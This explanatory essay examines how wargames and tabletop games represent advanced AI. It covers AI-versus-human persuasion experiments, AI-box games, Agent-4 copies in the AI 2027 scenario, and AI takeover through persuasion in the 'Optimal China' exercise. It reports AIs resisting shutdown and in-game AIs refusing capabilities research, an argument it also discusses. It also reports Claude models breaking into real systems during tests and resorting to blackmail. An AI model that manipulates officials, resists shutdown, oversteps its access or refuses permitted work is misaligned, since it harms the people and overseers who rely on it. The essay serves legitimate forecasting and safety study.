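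A player may not need to make as many claims as an AI does. After coaching, the debaters made a reported 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies a total of fewer than five. The slowed-down AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or they were doing something else that the AI wasn't. Across all 13 groups in the first two experiments, the number of claims correlated closely with persuasiveness, but this doesn't show that a person who recites more facts will catch up. Salvi's experiment fits the idea that length matters. The researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at a time, so it wrote less than its human opponents, and without personal information it was not clearly more persuasive than they were.

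A player might also be tempted to sound more certain. Liu and colleagues found that Claude's use of words such as "completely" and "totally" might explain part of its lead. But in the 2026 experiments, the AI used fewer of these words than the human persuaders and still won.

Players can easily personalise their arguments, probably better than the AI systems in these experiments did. A player who has worked for years with the person playing the president knows much more about them than six demographic facts. The experiments give little reason to think that demographic facts help much, but they did not test the effect of knowing someone well. The AI-box games between friends suggest that this can matter a great deal.

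Patience is harder to judge. The human persuaders showed no sign of tiring over a run of conversations, but each conversation ended after at most ten exchanges. An AI could return to the same official every day for months, which a player can't do in a four-hour game. It is unclear whether this would help. Claude's shrinking lead in the quiz suggests that people learn to discount a persuader they have caught misleading them. If so, a deceptive AI might do better with a few well-chosen conversations than with hundreds.

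The last advantage is that an AI can hold many conversations at once, which a single player cannot imitate. These experiments compared individual conversations, so they didn't measure this advantage, but their logistics give some idea of it. In the first two 2026 experiments, it took 275 people to hold about 4,200 conversations, while the unconstrained AI models held almost 6,500. An AI that is no better than a good canvasser in any one conversation could still have far more influence by talking to everyone who matters.

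### Opinions, money and resolve

The experiments mostly measured shifts of a few points in people's opinions. Changing what people do with their money is a different task, and getting a committed person to act against an earlier decision is different again. In stories where an AI talks its way past a guard, the AI has to do the last of these.

An average shift of 13 points may matter a lot in an election, but it might achieve nothing with a guard. Suppose a guard's agreement with the statement "I should release this AI" rises from 5 to 18 out of 100. That shift is as large as the best systems produce on policy questions, but the guard still won't release the AI. Averages can also hide people who change sides. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of those who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the human groups. That is a large effect, but these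 people had only given an opinion in a survey, had not promised anyone to keep it, and lost nothing by changing it.

There are now two good comparisons of AI and human persuaders on choices involving money. In Liu's quiz, a wrong answer meant less pay. In the fourth of the 2026 experiments, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The AI's relative advantage was therefore larger for giving than for opinions. However, the sums were tiny, and participants had no reason to decide in advance to refuse.

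*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. The study covered policy, finance and health, and measured commitments and spending as well as beliefs. The model changed both beliefs and behaviour, but the comparison group read information cards, so the results don't show whether a human persuader would have done better. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict whether it succeeded, so someone playing a scheming AI can't assume that using more of them will work better.

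Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found no sign that persuaders who are better at changing opinions are also better at changing behaviour. They had AI models ask people to sign real petitions, which meant entering a name and email address on another website. In the second of two experiments, talking to the AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign. But the models and instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. The instruction to provide information about the issue, among the best for changing opinions, was the worst of eight for getting people to sign, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

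Their exploratory analysis is even more relevant to a guarded box. The AI changed opinions mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, but increased signing mostly among people who did. The evidence is therefore thinnest for a gatekeeper who has resolved to refuse, because the AI would have to get an opponent to act.

Only the AI-box games directly tested persuasion against a stubborn guard, and humans played the AI in those games. It isn't clear that AI's lead over human persuaders would hold against such a guard. The 2026 researchers suggest several reasons why making more claims might help, two of which have opposite implications here. More claims may make the listener more likely to meet the one argument they can't resist, in which case volume should also work on a stubborn guard. Or a long list of claims may just look like a strong case, which wouldn't impress a guard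 who has decided to ignore the merits. The data don't show which explanation is right.

Lasting effects also matter less when the target is a guard. When the researchers asked people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable, and the effect on donations had also disappeared. An AI that needs a minister's support for a year would therefore have to keep persuading the minister, whereas one that needs a guard to open a door has to be persuasive for only a few minutes.

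### The dispute over a ceiling

Players usually portray a superhuman AI, which today's systems are not, so the present gap in persuasiveness between people and AI systems only partly shows how well a human player can stand in for one. That also depends on how much more persuasive than a skilled person anything could be.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will remain a tool that people can control. They predict that it won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, particularly if those trained people work in teams with simple automated tools. If they are right, a skilled negotiator would be a nearly adequate stand-in for even a very advanced AI, at least in a single conversation. A commenter on their newsletter, *AI Snake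 Oil*, supported the prediction by arguing that people who notice someone thwarting their goals think about how it is happening and adapt, so the persuader has to keep adjusting to them.

Those who expect a large gap between human and AI persuaders note that some salespeople, politicians and cult leaders can get certain people to do remarkable things. Each may fail with most people, but they argue that a system with all of their skills, and the ability to tell which approach suits whom, would succeed with nearly everyone. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* adds that, beyond talking to its target, an AI could influence the target's close allies, constituents and social media until every sensible person seems to hold the false belief. Its author doubts that the truth would win out, since people rarely change their minds when everyone they trust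 believes something else.

The data count against a broad version of the first view, in which training is enough to keep people level with AI. Champion debaters lost despite hours of preparation and coaching, and experienced fundraisers lost by a factor of three even when arguing for their own cause. But nobody has properly tested Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction, which is about persuading people to act against their own interests. Giving 20 pence to a children's charity barely goes against a person's interests. The quiz was a closer test because people lost money by following Claude's bad advice, but they followed it because they didn't know the answer. Persuading someone to harm themselves by mistake is easier than persuading them to do it knowingly. The debaters also worked alone. Five or six of them typing at the same speed could together have matched the AI's word count in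 the time one took to write a message, and a team with a good set of prepared facts might have done better still.

Several results suggest a fairly low limit on how much a single conversation can persuade someone. Experts matched the AI once it had to write at their speed. Eight different strategies for getting people to sign petitions all had similar effects, which suggests that technique matters less than getting people to listen at all. AI has also improved more slowly at persuasion than at other skills. The best version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points in the 2025 study, and the newer systems in the first two expert experiments averaged 13.9 points. The two studies used different issues, so the comparison is loose, but the improvement is much smaller than AI's improvement in mathematics over the same period.

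The experiments also weaken the argument from exceptional talent, because they found surprisingly little of it. The highest estimate for any individual human was 9.9 points, barely above the average for coached debaters. If persuasion depended on rare gifts, a tournament with 1,154 entrants should have included a few people who far outdid the rest. Still, a cult leader would have little chance to use their talents in a 14-minute chat with a stranger. Cult leaders work in person, over months, on followers who have often cut themselves off from everyone else.

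The case for a large gap is strongest for influence that runs through many people at once, which these experiments cover least. Even if a single conversation can persuade someone only so much, that would not limit an AI that can hold thousands of conversations and control much of what its target reads. A skilled player is therefore a reasonable, if somewhat weak, substitute for an AI that has to win over one stranger in one chat. No measurements show how far the player falls short of an AI that works on an entire ministry, or on one guard who has sworn not to give in.

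## How games make up for missing speed, numbers and skill

The person playing an AI is short of time above all. Suppose a 30-minute round stands for three months. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which about 300,000 copies of a misaligned AI, Agent-4, each think about 50 times as fast as a person. In one round, each copy would do 0.25 years × 50 = 12.5 years of thinking, and all the copies together would do 300,000 × 12.5 years = 3.75 million years. The player has half an hour and spends some of it talking to the other players.

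| Who is thinking | Thinking time in one round | Compared with the AI player |
|---|---|---|
| AI player | Half an hour | 1 |
| One copy at human speed, without sleep | Three months | About 4,400 times |
| One copy of Agent-4 | 12.5 years | About 219,000 times |
| All copies of Agent-4 | 3.75 million years | About 66 billion times |

The exact figures matter little. A July 2025 note in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) moved the forecasters' median date for a superhuman programmer a year and a half later, but even a copy that thought only five times as fast as a person would have 15 months per round. The calculation also leaves out quality. In the scenario, a single copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any person, even at human speed.

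Part of the gap affects every player, not just the one playing the AI. The person playing the president, for example, represents a whole government. If 1,000 officials worked on the crisis throughout, they would do 250 years of work. Agent-4's copies would do 15,000 times as much, so a game that gives every player the same half hour overstates how much the government can do relative to Agent-4.

### Why the copies don't add up

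The figure of 3.75 million years overstates what the copies could achieve, because they would spend much of that time waiting or duplicating each other's work. In the scenario, all this labour makes algorithmic progress only about 50 times faster, because the company lacks the computing power to run enough experiments. Over three months, that comes to 12.5 years of ordinary progress. Suppose ordinary progress takes 1,000 human researchers. They would need 12,500 years of labour to get as far, so the copies would use 300 times as much labour for the same result.

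Copies also help less when the steps of a task have to happen in order. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the limit. If a share s of the work has to proceed one step at a time and N workers can divide the rest, they finish 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N) times as fast as one worker. With 300,000 copies, the work goes just under 100 times as fast as with one copy when s is 1%, and just under ten times as fast when s is 10%. Political plans have many steps that depend on earlier ones, and many of those steps also depend on other people. A one-day wait for a minister's reply would seem like 50 days to a copy that thinks 50 times as fast as a person.

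Running AI copies faster also leaves hardware for fewer of them. *AI 2027* includes a chart showing that the company can run many slow copies or fewer fast ones. If it could halve the number of copies and double their speed, the total working time would stay the same, but each copy would have 25 years per round. That would be better for a long chain of reasoning but worse for holding thousands of conversations at once.

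Such conversations are easy to divide among many copies of an AI, as is the work of searching millions of lines of code for flaws. A lone player is least able to match the AI's many copies on these tasks. The extra copies would add much less in a negotiation with one suspicious government.

### Longer rounds and prepared scripts

Longer rounds give the AI player more time to think, but they hardly make up for the AI's speed. A five-day game with 40 hours of play and eight rounds would give the player five hours per round, ten times as long as before. One copy of Agent-4 would still have about 22,000 times as long as the player. The extra hours are worth having, though, because a few hours of planning might be enough to think of the backdoor that a reader of *AI 2027* suggested and the players had missed.

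Games also take a lot of time, and senior officials can seldom spare even an afternoon. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) notes that full-scale wargames often last several days and can take more than a year to plan. Their own game, *Intelligence Rising*, takes four to five hours, or about three in an abbreviated version, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). One of its creators told Axios that attempts to shorten it further had failed.

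Giving the AI player more time may expose a shortage of time for the referee. Someone who played both a 90-minute game and an AI Futures exercise of more than six hours thought they learned about as much from each. In both, they wanted accurate responses to the players' creative strategies but got only what the referee had time to improvise. An AI player with five hours to plan will produce more moves, and the referee will have to judge them all.

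Organisers can instead work out the AI's moves before the game and script them. RAND did this in its Robot Insurgency exercise, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) after four runs. In the two-hour exercise, participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. In the first turn, they faced a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. In the second, set about a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack and were spreading through digital infrastructure around the world, with no known motive.

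Scriptwriters can take months and consult specialists, so the AI's moves can be much better thought out than anything a player would improvise. But a scripted AI can't respond to what the participants do. This is hardly noticeable in a game with only two turns, because the participants recommend a response and the exercise soon ends. In a longer game, the AI would continue with its plan even after the other players had made it pointless.

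A script also fixes some of the conclusions in advance. Many participants thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to the rogue agents because they had already spread so far. That spread was written into the script, so the game isn't evidence that a real AI could achieve it. The game still served RAND's purpose, which was to find out what information, capabilities and plans officials would want before such a crisis. For example, participants wanted quick attribution, because they favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI.

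### Several people, or thousands, playing one AI

A team can come up with more ideas than one person. In *The Treacherous Turn*, a tabletop role-playing game from 2023, the players jointly act as one misaligned AI, and the game master plays the people who oppose it. The game's *Web Tool* page explains that each player typically controls one of the AI's specialisations. In the introductory scenario, the AI is a confined game-playing system whose score depends on expressions of human happiness. *AI takeover tabletop RPG The Treacherous Turn* describes an early version that placed the AI in a nursing home.

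The game also has a rule for computation, which matters most in a slower mode of play called long mode. The players spend the AI's compute points on computational actions, and the web tool tracks when each action finishes as game time passes. The players don't have to do the thinking that these actions represent, so an AI that acquires more computing power can do more per turn, however slowly its players think. The players still have to choose how to spend the points, but a group of people can easily manage a budget of this kind.

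The rules can restrict the AI's skills as well. According to The Treacherous Turn's *Downloads* page, the AI in the introductory scenario is strong in physical, "agentic" and epistemic theory but has no digital theory, although many of its obstacles are digital. Players can follow restrictions like this easily, because they only have to refrain from using something they know.

Five players contribute two and a half hours of thought in half an hour, which is tiny compared with 12.5 years. It matters more that several people plan for the AI while one game master has to think for all of humanity, so for once the AI's side has more brainpower. But the game master also decides what works, and the designers wanted above all to make the game fun. The introductory scenario rewards outlandish plans and makes progress easy. A group that takes over the world in it may have thought of some new strategies,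 but it hasn't shown that they would work.

Sharing the role is also difficult because the players have to agree on what they represent. Three people played the AI in *The Endgame*, a game that D. Scott Phoenix tested in Berkeley with about 40 players. Other teams represented AI companies, governments, investors and the public. Some testers weren't sure whether the AI team represented an autonomous superintelligence or people misusing powerful models.

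A game of that size is called a megagame. Someone discussing the idea online suggested a much larger team for the AI, with a live stream's audience playing it together and exchanging ideas far faster than the people in the room could. Even that would fall far short. If 10,000 viewers each thought for half an hour, they would supply 5,000 hours of thought, or about seven months. Matching one copy of Agent-4 would take some 219,000 viewers, and matching all the copies would take eight times the world's population.

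Crowds are also bad at turning many thoughts into one plan. In 1999, Kasparov played chess against tens of thousands of people who voted on their moves over the internet. They had a day for each move and strong players to advise them, and Kasparov won. A crowd playing the role of an AI would have only minutes for each move, and any member could reveal its plans to the other teams. It would imitate the AI's breadth of knowledge better than its ability to plan, because only one member needs to know about an obscure law or a weakness in a particular company's security.

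### Secrets and assistants

An AI player can also seem cleverer by knowing things the others don't. A game designer who had attended the test of *The Endgame* proposed a successor in which the AI's current abilities would probably be secret. The other teams would have to guess whether it could already break into their systems, and might learn the answer too late. Secrecy weakens the other teams without improving the AI's plans, but those teams can find it hard to tell the difference.

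In *Intelligence Rising*, teams can keep some of their actions secret, and this works well even against other humans. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that players often stole AI secrets unnoticed and that their victims were frequently blindsided near the end of the game. They also found that governments' build-up of military power could be less destabilising than a build-up of cyber power, possibly because the military build-up had to happen in public.

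A referee could go further and show the AI player the other teams' private messages, on the grounds that a real AI might be running their email. This would make up for the player's lack of the AI's surveillance skills. But it is easy to overdo, because a real AI that reads people's email leaves traces. Unless the referee gives the defenders some chance to notice them, the rules make the AI impossible to detect. Secrets also make the referee's job harder. The facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* found it harder to follow the story online, where players held many parallel video chats and sent private messages.

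AI assistants are the only device that adds real machine speed. A chatbot could draft the AI player's messages, look up facts and check plans for flaws. In a typed game, this might remove much of the handicap of slow writing. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a project by the CIA and In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence, on similar partnerships between people and conversational AI.

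The player then becomes the bottleneck. At 250 words a minute, a person who did nothing but read for half an hour would get through 7,500 words. *AI 2027* puts human thought at about 10 words a second, and one copy of Agent-4, at 50 times that speed, would produce those 7,500 words in 15 seconds. The player will therefore use a tiny part of what an assistant could write, and will choose that part with human judgement. Opponents may have assistants too, which would be realistic but would cancel some of the advantage. The next step is to remove the bottleneck by letting the AI system play the role itself, as in the NATO crisis game that *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) evaluates.

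### Abilities that rise each round

A game that covers a year or more of AI progress also has to make the AI stronger over time. In the proposed successor to *The Endgame*, the AI players would do little at first except watch. Each new model would earn money for the company that built it, but might also be dangerous. As better models appeared, the AI players would unlock abilities such as launching cyberattacks, persuading people, and taking control of money, computing power and eventually military units. By about the sixth tier, the AI would be almost impossible to stop unless everyone else put all their effort into fighting it.

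Tiers have several advantages over improvisation. The AI player knows what the AI can do, the referee doesn't have to invent its powers under pressure, and two runs of the game can use the same list. Unlike the other devices, tiers also address the problem that the player stays the same while the AI improves.

But a list of tiers is a forecast of the order in which an AI will gain its abilities, and that order can decide the game. The designer has to choose, for example, whether the AI learns to manipulate ministers before or after it learns to break into data centres. A player in another AI exercise concluded that a great deal depended on when abilities such as superhuman persuasion arrived. If persuasion comes first, the AI can talk its way to the later tiers, whereas if hacking comes first, people may get a frightening but survivable warning and shut the AI down. The sixth tier is even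 more decisive, because it makes the AI unstoppable by definition, so the AI will win any game that lasts long enough to reach that tier.

One reader of that player's account liked the idea of rolling dice to choose among plausible orders, which at least makes the assumption visible. If organisers ran the game ten times with persuasion early and ten times with it late, they could see how much the timing matters, but not which timing is right.

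### When the referee supplies the ability

All the devices so far except the tiers leave the AI player with human skills. A referee can instead give the AI an ability that nobody in the room has. The player says what the AI attempts, the referee estimates the chance of success, and a dice roll determines the outcome. This takes seconds and works for any ability. It is also the only way for a game to include an AI that is qualitatively better than people, not just faster or more numerous.

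The game is then limited by the referee's imagination instead of the player's. To set the odds for a superhuman hacker, the referee has to know what such a hacker could do, which is no easier than playing one. Two sensible referees may set very different odds. In *The Endgame*, teams could simply declare what they were doing, and the game designer who watched found it hard to tell what the referee would allow.

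Small disagreements grow when a plan has several steps. Suppose that a takeover needs three successful rolls in a row:

- A referee who gives each step a 50% chance will see the AI win 0.5³, or about 13%, of games.
- At 70% per step, the AI wins about 34% of games.
- At 90% per step, it wins about 73%.

The first referee would conclude that AI takeover is unlikely and the third that it is probable, entirely because they chose different odds. Playing more games won't fix this. After 1,000 games at 70% per step, the organisers would know the AI's win rate to within about three percentage points, but that rate would still depend on the referee's choice of 70%.

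The game can still show what follows if the opinion is right. If a dice roll gives the AI control of a power grid, the other players have to decide whether to negotiate, retaliate or blame each other. Those decisions are the part of the result worth keeping, because people really make them and may surprise the referee.

Assumptions can also carry over from one game to the next. The AI Futures Project's early exercises informed *AI 2027*, and later exercises start from that scenario. If the early players overestimated how quickly an AI would become a brilliant hacker, that belief could have entered the scenario and become part of the setting for later games. Agreement between the scenario and the games would then be weak evidence for either.

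A single judgement can determine the outcome of a game. In the Washington exercise, the players unplugged the world's servers but decided, without a dice roll, that they had lost to an AI still hiding on a few computers.

By the earlier calculation, ten surviving copies still running at 50 times human speed would do 125 years of thinking in three months, which is 30,000 times less than 300,000 copies would do. They would probably run more slowly as well, since the company in *AI 2027* needs specialised hardware to run its AI so fast. They would also find few other servers to hack, because most would be unplugged. The shutdown had therefore taken away most of the AI's advantage in numbers and perhaps much of its speed. The AI still had its superior intelligence, but that was the one advantage the players could not act out.

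The players may still have been right, since a patient AI could wait for people to switch their computers back on. But they could have tested more of their verdict by playing on, with the AI player confined to a few machines and everyone else hunting for those machines. If the AI player had failed, the players would have learned which of the AI's needs, such as money, electricity or human helpers, gave the hunters a chance to find it, though this wouldn't have shown that a superintelligence would fail.

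### Takeover by persuasion

In 2026, the AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa reported on "Optimal China", a run of the AI Futures exercise in which China was competent, deeply worried about AI, and unwilling to accept either human extinction or American dominance in AI. The other players acted as they expected the real governments and companies to act. The AI player drew the AI's goals from a range of possibilities, some aligned with people's wishes and some not, and the AI won easily.

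Kwa concluded that an AI could effectively take over by persuasion quite early in the game, when it was very good at persuading people but not yet superhuman. Once AI advice became good enough, everyone who mattered strategically needed an AI adviser. The AIs used any conflict between people to advance their own goals. People under their influence could also rewrite the document that set out how the AI should behave, so that it reflected the AI's values. This could make an AI that had accepted human control dangerous.

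But Kwa wasn't sure that AIs will be as persuasive in real life as they are in these games. Rival governments could plausibly feel forced to take AI advice even if it is only useful, because a government without it would fall behind. Whether the advisers can then steer every government towards the AI's goals depends on how persuasive they are, and a game can easily exaggerate that. A referee who lets an AI win over a hostile minister in one meeting is assuming a much larger effect than the shifts in strangers' opinions that researchers have measured.

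Players can be too generous to the AI even without a referee. Someone playing a minister has to decide whether the minister would believe an AI adviser. A player who expects AI to be irresistibly persuasive may give in because that seems realistic, even if the person playing the AI hasn't said anything very convincing. If most players come to these games worried about AI, this error will tend to exaggerate the AI's power.

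Such errors can affect comparisons between games less than they affect the result of any one game. Kwa had earlier played a version in which the US government, rather than China's, was competent and worried, and led an international agreement to pause AI development. The humans won that game easily. If the AI was equally persuasive in both games, the different results must have another cause, and Kwa pointed to leverage. China had less computing power and international influence than the US, and couldn't get even economic partners such as Brazil to support its proposal. The comparison is based on only one game of each kind, with goals drawn at random, and Daniel Kokotajlo thought that China could have played more aggressively.

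In the same run, the AI player had to represent many copies of the AI. Copies with different instructions often came into conflict, so the player portrayed several factions. One reader objected that this was too few, and expected thousands or millions of AIs with separate goals. The reply was that the five largest factions in the game controlled about 90% of the computing power, money and access to powerful people. The AIs in OpenAI's data centres alone made up 20% of the AI population at first and slightly more than half at one point. One person can reasonably portray the AIs that matter most if real computing power is this concentrated, but will make the AIs look far more united than they are if it is spread more widely.

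### A game in which nobody plays the AI

*Intelligence Rising* avoids most of these problems because nobody plays the AI. The players form four or more teams, usually two governments and two technology companies. On each turn, which covers about two years, a team chooses two policy actions and decides how to spend its research effort. AI is a technology that the teams develop level by level, up to systems that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

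Each team that deploys such a system rolls dice to determine whether the system is safe, and a single unsafe system is enough for the story to end badly. If every system had an 80% chance of being safe, for example, the chance of a good ending would fall from 80% with one system to about 51% with three. The dice rolls represent one danger of a race without requiring anyone to imitate a superhuman mind.

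The most useful results therefore come from players in human roles. Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. No team in these games delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost every game. When teams agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly, some usually defected. Players didn't need superhuman abilities to behave this way, but the rules may have encouraged it. Teams had victory conditions to meet, so a player who delays near the end of an afternoon's game gives up the win, and no player has to live in the world that follows.

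The drawback is that the game sets the AI's danger all at once instead of move by move, so the AI has no strategy. It can't hide, bargain or set two governments against each other before the final roll, so a takeover like the one in Kwa's game can't happen. Even when the teams agree to wait until they can verify that a system is safe, a roll typically still shapes the ending.

Cautious assumptions can make a game understate the pace and power of AI. The designers of *Intelligence Rising* made AI progress faster than they themselves expected, partly to shake the players' assumptions and partly to keep the geopolitical setting familiar. They later found the faster pace surprisingly accurate, so a game based on their own expectations would have been too slow. Players also tended to resist the idea that one company could become rich enough to control the future. The facilitators couldn't tell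 whether the players were judging markets soundly or failing to imagine something unfamiliar. A referee who shared the players' doubts would have kept the AI companies, and whatever they built, weaker than they might turn out to be.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that much depended on the facilitators. Only three people ran the games in the study. They had helped design the game and they wrote the study, and they were similar in age, gender and academic background. The stories relied on their knowledge, and they acknowledge steering the stories both explicitly and implicitly. They differed somewhat in how they decided whether an advanced AI was safe, and the ending often depended on that decision. They also shared lessons with each other, so their conclusions aren't independent. For 26 of the 43 games, nobody had filled in the form for recording what happened.

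Wargamers sometimes appoint a separate group, known as a white cell, to judge the moves, or use a matrix that weighs each action by the resources behind it. Organisers of AI games could also write down the odds before play begins, ask specialists in hacking or diplomacy to set them, and run the game again with different odds. A separate group can correct a referee's bias towards a favourite story, but it can't supply knowledge of superhuman abilities that none of its members has.

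The players had trouble even with human roles. Most came from Europe and North America and were more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones, though it wasn't clear that their confidence made them more accurate. When an election in the game changed the party in power, even Americans struggled to switch between playing a Democratic president and a Republican one.

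## How players distort an AI's goals and character

Nobody has met a superhuman AI, so a person playing one has to invent its goals and character as well as its actions. By contrast, the Americans who struggled to switch from playing a Democratic president to a Republican one had seen many presidents from both parties.

Errors about an AI's goals are harder to allow for than errors about its ability. A human player is less capable than the AI, so the game understates what the AI could do, and the lower-bound argument relies on this. Errors about goals have no predictable direction. A player may make the AI more hostile or more loyal than a real one would be, or interested in things it would ignore, and a more skilful player won't necessarily portray its goals more accurately. Four errors are especially tempting: giving the AI human motives, borrowing its story from fiction, playing many copies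 of it as one villain, and playing it as a passive tool.

### Human motives

When someone threatens to switch the AI off, the person playing it may feel afraid or insulted. An AI could resist the shutdown without such feelings, because it can't achieve most goals once it is off. An AI whose only goal is to finish a task has no reason to punish anyone after the threat has passed, and it might even accept the shutdown if another system were going to finish the task. An insulted player is more likely to keep resisting and then take revenge.

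Even self-preservation, the priority that the dice gave Adler's AI, can mean something different for a program than for a person. An AI might count itself preserved if its weights were stored on a disk, if one copy kept running, or if a successor had the same goals. If it cared only about its goals, it would let people delete it and run such a successor instead, but a player who thinks of deletion as death would probably refuse.

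*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* addresses the fear that current training methods might produce a tangle of inhuman drives that happen to earn high rewards in training but lead to catastrophe once the AI is more powerful or faces unfamiliar situations. Players would find it hard to act out drives that make no sense to them. If training had left an AI with a strong preference for making every task look finished, for example, most players would probably portray this as ambition or vanity, the nearest motives they know.

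Some real behaviour is hard to act out for a different reason. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic at first thought the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later regretted making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own account of them. In the most serious case, the model kept describing its surroundings as a simulation despite considerable evidence that they were real. When researchers replayed the case with stronger evidence, the model more readily acknowledged that it might do real harm, but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

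Anthropic calls this misreading of the evidence biased reasoning, and people do it too. But a player who knows that the targets are real can only pretend to misread it. Someone who is pretending will tend to plan deceptively and hide their actions, whereas Claude never tried to conceal what it had done.

### Borrowed plots

A player with half an hour to decide the AI's next move can save time by following a familiar story, in which the machine secretly wakes up, waits for its chance and turns on its makers. *The Treacherous Turn* has this kind of plot built in, and its players spend the game scheming against humans, as Kokotajlo explained in *The Treacherous Turn is finished! (AI-takeover-themed tabletop RPG)* (2023). Playing it may produce new ideas about how a takeover could work, but it can't show whether an AI would scheme, because the rules require the players' AI to do so.

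Players who know the clichés about AI may overcorrect by avoiding lines that a real system might produce. *Chatbots as Unwitting Actors* (2019) describes a podcast segment based on a dating show, in which two chatbots and a human host tried to pass as human and win a date. When asked what it was looking for in a date, the chatbot Mitsuku answered "a way to wipe out the human virus". The paper remarks that a human performer playing a robot might have been accused of overdoing the part. The other chatbot, Zo, said it would save its sweater from a burning house. A careful actor might have rejected Mitsuku's line as too villainous and Zo's as too silly.

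Stories about evil machines can also influence the machines. Claude resorted to blackmail in some of Anthropic's tests, and the company traced this to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. A player who has the AI blackmail an engineer may be copying a film, but the plot can still be a fair forecast, because Claude was in a sense copying such stories too. The forecast can also go out of date quickly, since Anthropic says it has completely removed the behaviour from newer models.

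### People who posed as bots

The largest body of evidence on how people imitate machines comes from *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023), an online game in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with a stranger or a bot and then guessed which it was. The designers didn't want anyone to pose as a bot, so they never told players what their partners had guessed. Many players posed as bots anyway, writing with perfect spelling and punctuation, ignoring slang, refusing to give opinions or personal details, and beginning messages with "As an AI language model".

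Players who used such phrases to pose as bots were no more likely to be mistaken for one. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, 75.3% of their partners still decided they were talking to a human, while people recognised human partners 73% of the time across the whole game. When real bots used similar phrases, people identified them 67.9% of the time, compared with 60% for bots in general.

The people most often mistaken for bots commonly reused replies that bots had given them in earlier games. The equivalent for someone playing an AI would be to copy from records of how AI agents behave, instead of acting out a general idea of a machine.

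Real bots also did not always behave as people expected a machine to. When a bot's message made no sense and seemed "too dumb", people often assumed a human was pretending to be a bot. If players in a crisis game judge an AI the same way, they could mistake a faithful portrayal for bad acting, which is a reason not to treat their approval as a sign of accuracy. This extrapolates a long way from two-minute chats with 2023 chatbots, which tested style rather than goals.

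### Drawing the goals at random

At the start of the AI Futures exercise, the AI player draws the AI's goals at random, by rolling dice or some other method, instead of choosing them. The goals may be aligned, misaligned or a combination of the two, and the player has to pursue whatever comes up.

This stops the AI player from choosing to be a villain just because villains are more fun. It also means the other players can't assume the AI is hostile, so they have to decide whether to trust it as well as work out how to stop it. That is much closer to the problem a real government or company would face.

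An AI with mixed goals can behave in ways that neither a hero nor a villain would. In the "Optimal China" game, the AI sought power eagerly but kept within some ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests missed its power-seeking because they mainly looked for flagrant misconduct, which the AI would have avoided anyway. The AI also partly wanted to follow its specification, the company's document on how it should behave, so the players used OpenAI's real one as a guide. They read it as putting principles such as human rights first and obedience to the system prompt, the standing instructions from whoever runs the model, second. When a power struggle broke out inside an American company, it therefore mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write that prompt. A player who improvised a character would probably not have thought of this.

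But somebody has to choose the distribution of goals, and that choice can determine how often the AI takes over. Suppose that misaligned AIs take over in 80% of games and aligned ones in 5%. If half of all draws are misaligned, the AI takes over in 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 5% = 42.5% of games. If only a fifth are misaligned, it takes over in 20%, even if everyone plays the same way. Organisers can avoid this problem by reporting results separately for each kind of goal. One exercise started from an optimistic mix, in which the AI followed its specification but also engaged in short-sighted reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how people graded its work). A participant later judged the exercise unrealistic.

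Drawing the AI's goal from cards also doesn't correct for how the player interprets it. A player who draws "promote human flourishing" still has to decide whether that means obeying an elected president or resisting one.

### AIs that refused to build their successors

Some of the most interesting games went against the stereotype. In *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, Manheim argued that AI systems, like people, have reason to refuse to build more capable AI, and might listen to this argument when people won't. People who had played in AI crisis games replied with stories of in-game AIs that had refused.

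In one exercise, all the AIs were misaligned, and they declined to start a rapid cycle of self-improvement because they didn't expect to be able to control the resulting superintelligences. A misaligned AI has the same problem as its makers if it can't ensure that its successor shares its goals. In another game, the American AI stopped improving AI after the US administration took over the company, and it demanded that people it trusted be put in charge. It was still willing to sabotage China's progress.

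One objection is that AIs would face the same pressures as people. An AI may think that if it refuses to build a successor, another company's AI will build one, and training may favour AIs that find convenient reasons to believe their successors will be safe. Someone replied that people race partly because they are unsure whether the danger is real, and that a more capable AI would have less doubt. Another reader thought refusal makes sense only if alignment is nearly impossible, since an AI slightly smarter than people might solve it.

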